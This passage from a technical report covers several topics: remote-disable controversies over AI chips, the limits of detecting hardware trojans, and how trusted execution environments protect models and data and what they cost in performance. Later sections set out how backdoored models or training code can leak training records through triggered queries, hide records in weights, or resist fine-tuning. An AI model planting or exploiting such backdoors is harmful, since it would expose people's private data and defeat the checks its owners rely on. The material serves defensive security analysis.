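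Whether a chip's maker could disable it remotely became a diplomatic issue in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, an AI accelerator, for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and hand over supporting documents.

The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as already mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had such a function. Its suspicion was not absurd, since a state that restricts a product for security reasons has a clear reason to want control over it after the sale.

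Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post on the company's website that nobody should add one either. He wrote that a built-in off switch would be a single point of failure that hackers or hostile states could find and use. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It had a built-in way for officials to listen in, and researchers found flaws in it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose backdoors, because customers abroad are unlikely to buy chips that the US government can turn off.

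The American proposal that drew the most attention is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House of Representatives has its own version. The act would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law, and exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Its supporters want to stop smuggling. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025.

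Checking a chip's location is technically different from disabling the chip. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Nothing in this check stops the chip from computing. But if a later rule required chips to shut down when they failed the check or couldn't reach the server, the same mechanism would become an off switch, and a network fault or a stolen signing key could trigger it. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it was developing monitoring software that customers could choose to install and use to see where their chips were. It again denied having any off switch.

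Neither side can easily settle the argument with evidence. If a regulator finds no off switch, one could still exist, and Nvidia can't prove that a circuit with tens of billions of transistors doesn't contain one.

### Why inspection, testing and measurement all fall short

The most thorough way to look for a trojan is to take a chip apart. Engineers remove it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and use software to reconstruct the network of gates. Warnecke and colleagues point out that the hardest part is then recognising a malicious function in a design the inspector has never seen. States could afford to do this for a few samples but not for every chip they buy. The process also destroys the chip, so the findings apply to other chips only if the foundry made them all alike. Inspecting an FPGA doesn't require a microscope, but the inspector has to decode a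 proprietary and often encrypted configuration file.

Testing is cheaper and leaves the chip intact, but it misses unknown triggers, as it does in models. A 3-by-3 patch of colour pixels, the size used in HAMLOCK, can take about 10⁶⁵ different values, so testers can't try them all, although patches close to the real trigger may also set it off. A trojan triggered by a counter is harder to detect, because it activates after a set number of inferences, whatever the inputs are. If the trojan in *FINN-Tro* is set to activate on the millionth inference, a test of 100,000 images won't reveal it.

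Testers can do better by comparing the chip's outputs with those of the same model running in software. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many outputs, and note that this can expose a discrepancy but not the trigger behind it. Comparing exact scores rather than just the predicted class should be more sensitive, since 30 substituted parameters would probably shift the scores for many normal images too. Comparing scores works best for whole-number arithmetic, which should give identical results on every chip. With floating-point numbers, Möller and colleagues showed that even untampered chips disagree in the last digits, so the tester has to decide how much disagreement to allow. The comparison doesn't help against a trojan that changes nothing until its trigger appears, such as the one in HAMLOCK.

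Side-channel comparison measures a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions and looks for differences from a chip known to be clean, called a golden chip. Even a dormant trojan uses a little power because its trigger circuit must keep checking for the activation condition. But the trojan in the spiking network added only one milliwatt to a total of about 3.6 watts, and two clean chips from the same production line can easily differ by more than that. Clements and Lao noted in 2018 that such methods become less sensitive to small trojans as manufacturing variation grows. If the designer or the supplier of a licensed block inserted the trojan, every chip contains it and there is no golden chip to compare against.

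ETSI describes machine-learning methods that try to work around these limits. Some learn to tell clean chips from altered ones by their power traces, which again requires clean examples. Others need no golden chip and search the gate-level design for gates that connect only weakly to the rest, as a trojan's often do. This search can find a trojan in a licensed block but not one that the foundry adds after receiving the design. A detector trained on predicted measurements also becomes less accurate as the foundry's process changes. Monitors built into a chip can watch for odd behaviour while it runs, but they take up space and power, which makes them hard to justify in a product bought for its efficiency.

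Buyers who can't detect a trojan can still make one harder to use. Warnecke and colleagues suggest shuffling the order in which software sends parameters to the accelerator, so that a trojan that identifies parameters by position replaces the wrong ones or none. Publishing the accelerator's design would let outsiders check it before manufacture, though a foundry could still build something else. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that security-critical uses need a production facility the buyer can trust.

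## How a trusted execution environment protects an AI workload

Anyone who can't inspect a chip has to trust its manufacturer, and a TEE relies on that trust. Its guarantees start from a secret key that the manufacturer puts into the chip. That key lets the owner of a model or the user of a service check remotely which software a machine is running before sending it anything secret.

### The parts of a TEE

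The root of trust is the hardware that all the other protections depend on, and no software can change it. In Nvidia's GPUs it includes a private key that the factory burns into the silicon. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) used patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages to piece together how these GPUs work. They report that only one small security processor on the GPU can use the key. Nvidia certifies the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine Nvidia GPU rather than a program imitating one.

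When a machine starts, each piece of software loads the next. Under secure boot, each piece first checks the next one's signature and stops if the signature is invalid. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that nobody can alter this firmware until the next reset. Under measured boot, the hardware also records a cryptographic hash of each piece, called a measurement, before it runs. A vendor may have signed dozens of versions, some with known flaws, and the measurements show which one is running.

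The processor then sets memory aside for the TEE and blocks access to it from other programs, the operating system and the hypervisor. It also encrypts that memory, using a separate temporary key for each confidential virtual machine. A circuit in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so an operator who taps the memory modules gets only ciphertext. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, the hardware also disables breakpoints and similar debugging tools, which would otherwise let the operator watch the program run.

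Attestation lets a remote party check which program a TEE is running. The hardware puts the measurements into a document and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. The remote party checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. The document can also contain a public key that the TEE has just generated. Without this key, an operator could show the attestation of a sound machine and then send the data to a different one. A correct measurement identifies the program but can't show that the model it runs behaves well.

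A TEE loses the contents of its memory when the machine restarts, so secrets that must survive a restart are sealed and stored on an ordinary disk. Sealing means encrypting data with a key that the hardware derives from its own secret and from the measurement of the running software. Only the same software on the same chip can derive that key again, so the owner can't decrypt the data after updating the software or moving it to another machine. Some designs tie the key to the software's publisher instead of its measurement. Cloud services often keep the key on a separate server that releases it only after attestation.

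### Processes, virtual machines and phones

Intel SGX protects a single process inside an area called an enclave. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models inside several kinds of TEE and describe the work each requires of a developer. An SGX program has a protected part and an unprotected part. Whenever execution leaves the enclave, for example to read a file, the processor saves the enclave's state and invalidates its caches. Splitting a program into these two parts by hand is laborious, so the researchers used Gramine, a small library that stands in for an operating system and encrypts stored files. The advantage of SGX is that the owner has to trust only the application and this library, not a full copy of Linux.

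Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so the owner can install ordinary Linux and run existing AI software unchanged. But the entire guest operating system is inside the boundary, and a flaw in any of its services could expose the data. The owner also has to set up disk encryption, which Gramine handles automatically. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX for complex workloads. Nvidia's confidential GPUs work only with a confidential virtual machine, so services that need these GPUs must use one.

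Arm TrustZone, common in phones and other small devices, divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Android or another ordinary operating system, and a secure world, which runs its own small operating system. The hardware labels each memory access with the world it comes from and blocks the normal world from secure memory. The device's maker usually decides what runs in the secure world, and all programs there share it, whereas a cloud customer can create a separate confidential virtual machine for each workload. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory or provide remote attestation by itself, although a manufacturer can add both. It suits small secrets such as payment keys and fingerprint data better than a large model, which would need far more secure memory than most phones set aside.

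### Protecting the user's data and protecting the model

A TEE can keep both the user's data and the developer's model secret during inference. A hospital that sends patient notes to a language model wants to protect its questions and the answers. A developer that has spent millions on training a model wants its weights and architecture to stay secret even when it runs on a rented machine or in a customer's building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as separate aims that need separate designs, and a system can achieve either without the other.

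The design has three parties: the model's owner, the user who supplies the data (here, a hospital) and the provider of the machines. Each assumes that the other two would read its secrets if they could. If the provider decrypts each question before passing it to the TEE, the weights are safe from the provider, but the hospital's notes are not. If the hospital's software instead encrypts the notes so that only the TEE can decrypt them, the notes are safe too, provided that the program inside doesn't log them. Unless the hospital, or someone it trusts, can read the program's source code, it has to take the model owner's word for that.

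For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the owner's staff should have no direct access to the weights. They cite a RAND Corporation report that requires the encryption key for such weights to be generated inside the TEE and stay there. Keeping the weights secret also helps protect the training data, because several of the attacks in earlier sections begin with reading the parameters. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic guide covers only inference, and an owner who wants to protect the data during training has to run the training inside a TEE as well.

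### One confidential request from start to finish

Suppose a developer rents a cloud machine with one Nvidia GPU to run a secret model, and a hospital sends the model a question. Before renting the machine, the developer encrypts the model's weights, puts them in the cloud's ordinary storage and keeps the decryption key on a key server. The developer also publishes the source code of the loader, the program that will decrypt and run the model inside the TEE.

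Whoever compiles the source code could secretly add a function that copies the weights or the questions. To guard against this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which every party compiles the same source and checks that it gets an identical file. The hash of that file is part of the measurement that everyone will expect. The loader can run many different models, so its measurement doesn't identify the weights.

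The cloud operator starts the confidential virtual machine, and the CPU measures it. The GPU driver inside that virtual machine then opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The driver and GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic (44 keys on an H100).

A verifier now checks both chips. For the GPU, it follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of that root in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked. It then compares the measurements in the GPU's signed report with the reference values Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. It checks the CPU in a similar way, using Intel's or AMD's certificates. Nvidia runs a service that checks the CPU and GPU evidence together.

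The loader sends its attestation document, which contains a fresh public key, to the developer's key server. If the document satisfies the server's rules, the server encrypts the model's key with that public key, and only the TEE can decrypt it. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient place to host the key server, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the rules and release the key to another program. A server on the developer's premises avoids this but takes more skill to build, since it has to validate attestation documents correctly. Wherever the key server runs, the developer has to withdraw permission from old versions of the loader, or an attacker could start a version with a known flaw and obtain the key.

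The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its protected memory. The GPU can't read that memory, so the driver re-encrypts the weights with a session key and places them in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them in its own protected memory.

The hospital's software can now request an attestation document, check it and encrypt the question with the public key in the document. The operator's network forwards the ciphertext. The virtual machine decrypts the question and passes it to the GPU through the staging area, and the GPU computes on the unencrypted data. The answer goes back the same way, and the virtual machine encrypts it for the hospital before it leaves the TEE.

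| Step | Whom the parties have to trust | What the cloud operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Building the loader | The people who audit the source code, and the makers of the build tools | The program, which contains no secrets |
| Checking the CPU and GPU | Intel or AMD, Nvidia, and whoever runs the verifier | Signed reports |
| Releasing the model's key | Whoever runs the key server or can edit its rules | An encrypted key |
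| Loading the weights | The chipmakers, and the software inside the virtual machine | Encrypted weights and their size |
| Sending the question | The hospital's own software, which checks the attestation | Encrypted text, its length and the time it arrives |
| Computing and returning the answer | The chipmakers, and the software inside the virtual machine | A busy GPU, then encrypted text |

People using the machine don't have to trust the cloud operator with their secrets, but they still depend on it to keep the machine running. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chips usually go through attestation once, at start-up, so this check doesn't delay individual requests.

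### Why accelerators were the hard part

A CPU's protection covers only the CPU and its encrypted memory. Disks and network cards are outside it, but this does little harm because they only store or carry data, which can stay encrypted. A GPU needs unencrypted data to calculate with, so encrypting the link to it isn't enough if the operator can read the GPU's memory. Researchers could design a protected GPU but couldn't change the ones on sale. Gu, Valdez and colleagues recount that this is why Graviton, a 2018 proposal to modify the unit that receives a GPU's commands, was only ever emulated. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without a TEE, can be up to 10,000 times slower, according to Chrapek and colleagues.

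Slalom (2019), the Stanford system that ETSI described, left the GPU unprotected and gave it only work that the TEE could disguise and check. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying an input x by a table of weights W:

y = W · x

This is a linear operation, so the TEE can hide the input by adding a random mask m before sending it out. The GPU returns:

W · (x + m) = W · x + W · m

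The TEE has calculated W · m in advance and subtracts it from the GPU's result. For example, with a weight of 3, an input of 5 and a mask of 40, the GPU receives 45 and returns 135. The TEE subtracts 120 (3 × 40) and gets 15, the correct product. Each input needs a new mask, because anyone who saw two inputs under the same mask could work out the difference between them.

The GPU's operator could also return a false result, so the TEE checks it with a secret list of random numbers r. It calculates r · W once and then tests whether:

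r · y = (r · W) · x

A wrong y will almost certainly fail this test. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the test takes about 2,000 multiplications, compared with a million for the full calculation. Nonlinear steps, such as ReLU, run inside the TEE.

Slalom protects the user's data but not the model, since the GPU needs the weights unencrypted. Data must also move between the TEE and the GPU at every linear layer. The method would be harder to apply to a transformer because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the TEE can't compute the correction in advance. Chrapek and colleagues consider such split designs weaker than running the whole model inside a TEE, and note that earlier work of this kind didn't cover large language models.

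### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator inside the TEE's boundary. The CPU's TEE can take exclusive control of an ordinary accelerator, but data then cross the link between them unencrypted. Alternatively, the accelerator can have its own root of trust, encryption and attestation. Nvidia chose the second design for its Hopper generation, and the H100 was the first commercial GPU with these features.

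In confidential mode, an H100 encrypts its traffic with the CPU and blocks the host computer from the protected part of its memory. It also hides most of its control registers, which the host normally uses to configure the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million register positions. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. The researchers asked Nvidia why those 1,042 remain visible. They also found that the GPU and its driver exchange some coordination data unencrypted, such as markers that show which command comes next. Most of the commands and bulk data that they could trace were encrypted. The driver signs some routine commands but doesn't encrypt them, such as those that erase freed memory, so the host can read them but can't alter them unnoticed. The researchers couldn't inspect Nvidia's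 closed CUDA software, which handles the model's own data.

The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and the firewall blocks the host from accessing it. To read the data, an attacker would have to open the package and probe its internal connections, an attack that Nvidia's threat model excludes.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links called NVLink. Hopper has a mode for such multi-GPU workloads called Protected PCIe. According to Nvidia, it places eight GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, so someone with physical access to those links could in principle read it.

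Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink. Gu, Valdez and colleagues described this as a future feature, but Nvidia now lists it for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured its effect on B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, so it is in working use.

It is less clear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that the B100 does, but they hadn't tested one. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that data stay encrypted in GPU memory, yet their list of the paths that the B200 encrypts includes only the CPU link, the command channel and NVLink. Nvidia's release notes confirm encryption between the processor and its external memory on the RTX PRO 6000, a different Blackwell GPU. External memory is easier to tap than memory inside the package, like the B200's, so Nvidia may have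 had good reason to encrypt only the former. Asad and Grunseid found no slowdown in the B200's memory, but fast encryption hardware might not cause one. Until better evidence appears, a buyer should assume that the B200 blocks access to its memory but should not count on encryption there.

| Location of the data | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
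| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a staging area | Encrypted, through a staging area |
| GPU memory | Plain, behind a firewall | Access blocked, encryption unconfirmed |
| Links between GPUs | Plain in Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |

Newer standards, TDISP and IDE, would let a GPU read the virtual machine's protected memory directly over an encrypted link, without the staging area. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support these standards, and Asad and Grunseid's machine didn't yet support them. For the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected area covering a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

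### What the protection costs

Three groups, all with a commercial connection, have measured the slowdown by running the same model with and without the protection. Intel supported Chrapek and colleagues, Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, and Nvidia tested its own product. In the table, "1,024 / 128" means 1,024 tokens of input and 128 of output. The figures show lost throughput, and those for SGX and TDX also cover the delay per token.

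| Measured by | Model | Hardware | Workload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama2 7B | Intel CPU with SGX | 1,024 / 128 | 4.8–6.2% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama2 7B | Intel CPU with TDX | 1,024 / 128 | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama2 7B | One H100 | Various lengths and batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
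| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | Four B200s | 1,024 / 2,048, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | 1,024 / 2,048, 32 requests at once | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | 1,024 / 256, 32 requests at once | 14.4% |
| Nvidia | Qwen3.5-397B | B300s | 1,024 / 1,024, 4–256 requests at once | 2.0–7.5% |
| Nvidia | Qwen3.5-397B | B300s | 8,192 / 1,024, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–3.6% |

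Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own table shows a loss of 2% or less in only two of the 14 settings it tested. The losses in the other 12 are still modest.

The 34–39% loss on a single B200 comes mainly from software. A serving program normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread and made some smaller changes, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, lost less than 1% at one typical question and answer length. Its largest loss was 6.5%, at a length of 4,096 / 1,024. These changes were not yet standard in the serving programs they tested, so an operator who only switches on confidential mode may well see the larger 34–39% loss.

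A related cost comes from the number of commands. The CPU has to submit each small GPU program, or kernel, over the encrypted command channel, which adds about 12 microseconds per submission. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, each step of text generation needed about 185 submissions:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured step grew by almost exactly that much, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and the model's throughput fell by a third. Developers can reduce this overhead by recording a sequence of kernels and submitting it as one unit. In a synthetic test, full recording cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. The fixed overhead also matters less with large batches, because each step does more useful work.

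Encrypting the links between GPUs slowed direct transfers by 11–18%, and software can't remove this slowdown. The effect on a whole service depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. They exchange a lot while processing the prompt and much less for each token of the answer, so the performance loss fell from 14.4% for short answers to a few per cent for long ones. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput. Training requires constant exchange, and on eight B200s it took 11–13% longer in two set-ups and 24% longer in a third that used 8-bit numbers.

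These percentages don't include every slowdown. In one test, data moved from the CPU to the GPU at 3.5 GB a second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 GB a second normally. At those rates, loading 100 GB of weights takes about 29 seconds instead of two. The delay matters more if the operator often swaps models than if the weights stay on the GPU for weeks. Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, which large services use to spread work over several machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the resulting slowdown or the time that attestation takes.

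CPU-only TEEs also have limits. When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model over two processors in one server, the performance loss under TDX rose to 12–24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230%. CPUs are also much slower than GPUs, even without a TEE. But they cost less to rent, and for small batches a confidential H100 was up to twice as expensive per token. At a batch size of 128, the two cost about the same.

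ETSI's warning that a TEE may not match the speed of a GPU was sound in 2020, when the GPU had to stay outside the TEE. It no longer holds for most language-model inference on a recent data-centre GPU with suitable software. An operator who loses 3% of throughput needs about 3% more GPUs to serve the same users. With unadapted software, an operator who loses 35% needs about 50% more, so the warning still holds there. It also holds for training, where the loss is over 10%, and for hardware without a confidential mode, where the designer must still choose between a protected processor and a fast one. Nvidia's older A100 has no such mode, and most phones run their models on accelerators that TrustZone doesn't cover by default.

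## What a trusted execution environment stops when the model itself carries a backdoor

A hospital that checks a TEE's attestation before sending patient notes learns that the chip is genuine and which program it is running. If someone planted a backdoor in the model or its code before the hardware measured them, the check still succeeds and the TEE runs the backdoor as the attacker wrote it.

### Attestation is not vetting

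A verifier can only compare the measurement, a hash of the model file, with a reference value that someone computed earlier from a copy they considered good. This shows whether the two files differ, but not which is safe. If the reference copy already contained a backdoor, the backdoored model passes the check and a cleaned version fails it.

ETSI made the same point in 2022, writing that running a program in a TEE "does not imply any kind of vulnerability remediation". The integrity checks it lists among TEE functions happen before the software starts. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018), which presents a design for outsourced training, similarly concludes that an enclave is enough only for code the user already trusts, and that users can trust code only if it is public and they can check it.

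A TEE can make a backdoor harder to find. Encryption that hides the weights from the cloud operator also hides them from an outside auditor. A filter that looks for suspicious outputs, like the one Luzon and colleagues tested, has to run inside the TEE because the operator sees only ciphertext. The owner therefore has to arrange any inspection or monitoring in advance.

How much a TEE helps depends on what the attacker still needs after planting the backdoor.

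### Data hidden in weights the attacker cannot read

Several of the attacks described earlier store training records in the model's parameters, and the attacker must later obtain the parameters to read the records. If the parameters are unencrypted only inside a TEE, neither a dishonest employee of the cloud provider nor a hacker who controls the operating system can copy them. ETSI names secure hardware as one of the main approaches against unauthorised memory access, and it works well in this case.

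Chiron extends this protection to guard against the company that supplied the training code. It keeps the finished model in enclaves, encrypted with a key that the company doesn't have. The company's code could still hide records in the weights, but the company never receives the file.

The records are still in the weights, though, and leak if the owner later publishes the model or an insider obtains the key. In federated learning, a TEE on a hospital's machine doesn't help against a malicious server, because the hospital sends the server its updated parameters by design. A small model may not stay secret even inside a TEE, since Feng and Tramèr recovered the relevant weights of a small network with fewer than 10,000 queries.

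### Data released in answers to triggered queries

An attacker who retrieves records through queries doesn't need access to the weights. The attacker sends the trigger over the normal encrypted connection, the model responds with a piece of its training data, and the TEE encrypts the response for the attacker. The isolation is working as designed, because a prediction service has to return answers. The operator can't see that the response contains stolen data.

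The owner can restrict who may query the model. In Chiron, only the user whose data trained the model can query it, which excludes even the company that wrote the training code. Two of Chiron's designers, Song and Shmatikov, had published the attack on training code a year earlier. Hunt and colleagues, who designed Chiron, acknowledged that a maliciously designed model could reveal its data to anyone allowed to query it, and wrote that no general remedy was available.

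The restriction stops the leak, and the TEE prevents the cloud operator from lifting it. This works for a bank that trains a fraud detector for its own use. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on customers' letters and opens it to the public can't use the restriction, because the attacker can sign up.

### Weights altered after the measurement

In the earlier hospital example, the loader's measurement doesn't cover the weights, so someone who controls the storage could swap the model without changing the attestation. The simplest remedy is to include the expected hash of the weights in the measured configuration and have the loader reject weights that don't match it.

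A signature or a secret key is a weaker check, because an old version of the model passes it too. Hunt and colleagues point out that SGX lets an enclave encrypt and hash stored data but doesn't guarantee that the data are the latest version. An operator could therefore restore a model that the owner had withdrawn after finding a backdoor in it. Hardware counters can reveal such a rollback, but they are slow and have other limitations. Other systems use additional machines to track the current version.

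Once the weights are in memory, whether an attacker can plant a backdoor by flipping bits depends on how the hardware protects that memory. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes how the SGX processors of the time encrypted and hashed data before moving them to the memory chips, so they could detect a changed bit when they read the data back. On such a machine, flipping a bit would presumably stop the program instead of changing its answers.

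Encryption without a hash gives less protection. Suppose the hardware encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding four 32-bit weights, and one flipped bit turns the whole block into random data when the processor decrypts it. Normal weights are mostly below 1, but a random 32-bit floating-point number has about a 46% chance of having a magnitude above 1,000 or not being a valid number. The chance that this happens to at least one of the four weights is about 92%. The attacker would probably wreck the model, which the owner would notice, but could hardly plant a precise backdoor.

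The H100 protects its memory with a firewall instead of encryption. The firewall doesn't stop Rowhammer, which changes memory cells without writing to them. As described earlier, the owner's defences are error-correcting memory and not sharing the GPU.

### Untrusted training code inside a TEE

A hospital may want to train a model with a company's secret program without letting the company see the hospital's records. A TEE stops the cloud operator from reading the program or the records, but the program itself can read the records and could send them to the company. The hospital therefore needs confinement, a barrier that stops code inside the TEE from communicating with the outside.

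Ryoan confines the company's secret program with a sandbox, a public program that runs inside the enclave and controls the secret one. The user first checks through attestation that the enclave is running Ryoan. Before loading the company's program, Ryoan examines its machine code and rejects it if it could reach memory outside its own area or call the operating system directly. The program may read files or use the network while it sets itself up. Once it receives the user's data, it loses that access and can only use temporary files in the enclave's memory.

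A program without network access can still leak secrets by encoding them in things the operator can observe, such as the number and size of its calls to the operating system. Ryoan therefore reads the whole input before the program starts, and pads or cuts the output to a length that depends only on the input's length. For a spam filter, that length could be the email's length plus a few bytes for the verdict. After each user request, Ryoan erases everything the program learned from the data.

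The program can still leak a little through the time it takes to finish. If it can stop at any of eight set times, the stopping time reveals log₂(8) = 3 bits. At that rate, leaking one CIFAR-10 colour image would take thousands of runs on the same image. A program with access to random numbers could pick different bits each time and, if the user kept resubmitting the image, eventually leak all of it. Making every run take the same time would close this channel, but every request would take as long as the slowest one. Hunt and colleagues left this fix for later work. They also excluded leaks through the processor's caches and patterns of memory access.

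Ryoan requires a program to retain nothing from its input, which conflicts with training because a trained model has to retain something from the data. Chiron gets around this by dividing the work between the company's secret code and a standard training library. The secret code, confined by Ryoan, chooses the type of model, the loss function, the training settings and any changes to the inputs. The library then runs the training outside the sandbox but inside the enclave. Everyone can inspect the library, and attestation shows that it is the expected version.

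This division stops the company's code from sending records out during training, but the code can still hide them in the model. Most of Song and colleagues' attacks require control of only the loss or the inputs. Chiron lets the secret code control both and doesn't check the resulting model. It protects against this leak only by restricting who can read or query the model afterwards.

### A starting model from a stranger

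An owner who fine-tunes a downloaded model inside a TEE can prove which file they started from. If the publisher built data traps into that file, correct training code will still copy private records into them, because the traps rely on the ordinary gradient calculation. Attestation will succeed despite the traps because that calculation ran correctly.

Whether a TEE protects the data depends on the type of backdoor. An attacker needs access to the finished weights to read the records captured by Feng and Tramèr's traps in transformers, so keeping the weights in the TEE prevents this. The backdoor that Zhang and colleagues describe returns customers' queries as ordinary text, so the TEE doesn't stop it.

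Fine-tuning may not remove a hidden behaviour either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent therefore never changes it. If the whole model were frozen, a buyer would notice that fine-tuning had no effect, so an attacker could more plausibly freeze only the part that contains the backdoor.

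The table assumes that the TEE itself works as intended.

| Situation | Does a TEE stop the attack? | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Records hidden in weights, attacker has no access to them | Yes | The owner never publishes the weights or releases their key |
| Records released in answers to triggered queries | No | Who may query the model |
| Weights file swapped before loading | Yes, if the loader checks it | The check must identify the exact version |
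| Bits flipped in memory | Partly | Whether the hardware hashes its memory, only encrypts it or does neither |
| Untrusted training code | Partly | Confinement blocks direct copying, but the code can store records in the model |
| Starting model with a backdoor | No | If the attacker needs the finished weights, keeping them secret still prevents the leak |

### Differential privacy under a malicious trainer

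Differential privacy can limit leaks through a model's answers, which a TEE can't. It is a property of a randomised training procedure M. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker initially puts the chance at 50% that a particular patient's record was in the data. After studying the model, the attacker can raise that probability to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. At ε = 8, the formal guarantee rules out very little, which explains how Feng and Tramèr could extract so much from models with loose settings.

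The limit applies however the attacker uses the finished model, because a triggered answer is calculated from the weights and can't reveal more about a record than the weights do. But the limit is per record, so with δ at zero, a patient who appears in ten records has a limit based on 10ε.

A malicious trainer can falsely claim to have followed the procedure, because nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the trainer limited each record's gradient and added the required noise. The training code could skip both steps, or add noise that its author can reproduce and later subtract. It could also follow the procedure and then overwrite the low-order bits of the weights with patient records.

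Attestation can enforce differentially private training. The data owner reads a public training program that implements differential privacy, computes its measurement, and releases the data's decryption key only to a TEE running that program. The program must also be the only code that can change the weights before they leave the TEE. It should get the randomness for its noise from the processor, because the operator controls the operating system.

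Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, treat differential privacy as independent of TEEs. They write that data owners need a program that protects the privacy of their data and a resulting model with no traces leading back to them. A TEE with confinement can meet the first need, and differential privacy can largely meet the second. ETSI describes Myelin (2018), an early system from the University of California, Berkeley, that combines the two. It compiles the core training routines into a small library that runs entirely inside the TEE. ETSI reports that adding differential privacy caused little or no slowdown.

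The training program doesn't have to be entirely public. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee holds for any loss function, as long as the program calculates each record's gradient from only that record and the current weights. A company could keep its loss function secret inside a sandbox, while public code outside it limits the size of each gradient and adds the noise. The secret code must not carry information from one record to the next, or a single record could affect many gradients. Erasing the code's memory after every record, as Ryoan does after every request, would prevent this, but could be very slow for a dataset of millions of records.

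Differential privacy also makes models less accurate, as Zhang and colleagues found. It doesn't protect the service from a slow-down backdoor in the training code or the starting weights, because such a backdoor doesn't depend on any private record.

### Attested training and signed models

The same approach can document a whole training run. The TEE hashes the training program, dataset, starting weights and settings, and signs a statement that links these hashes to the hash of the finished model. A buyer can then confirm that the model came from those inputs and that nobody edited the weights afterwards. If someone later finds poisoned records in the dataset, the statements also show which models were trained on it.

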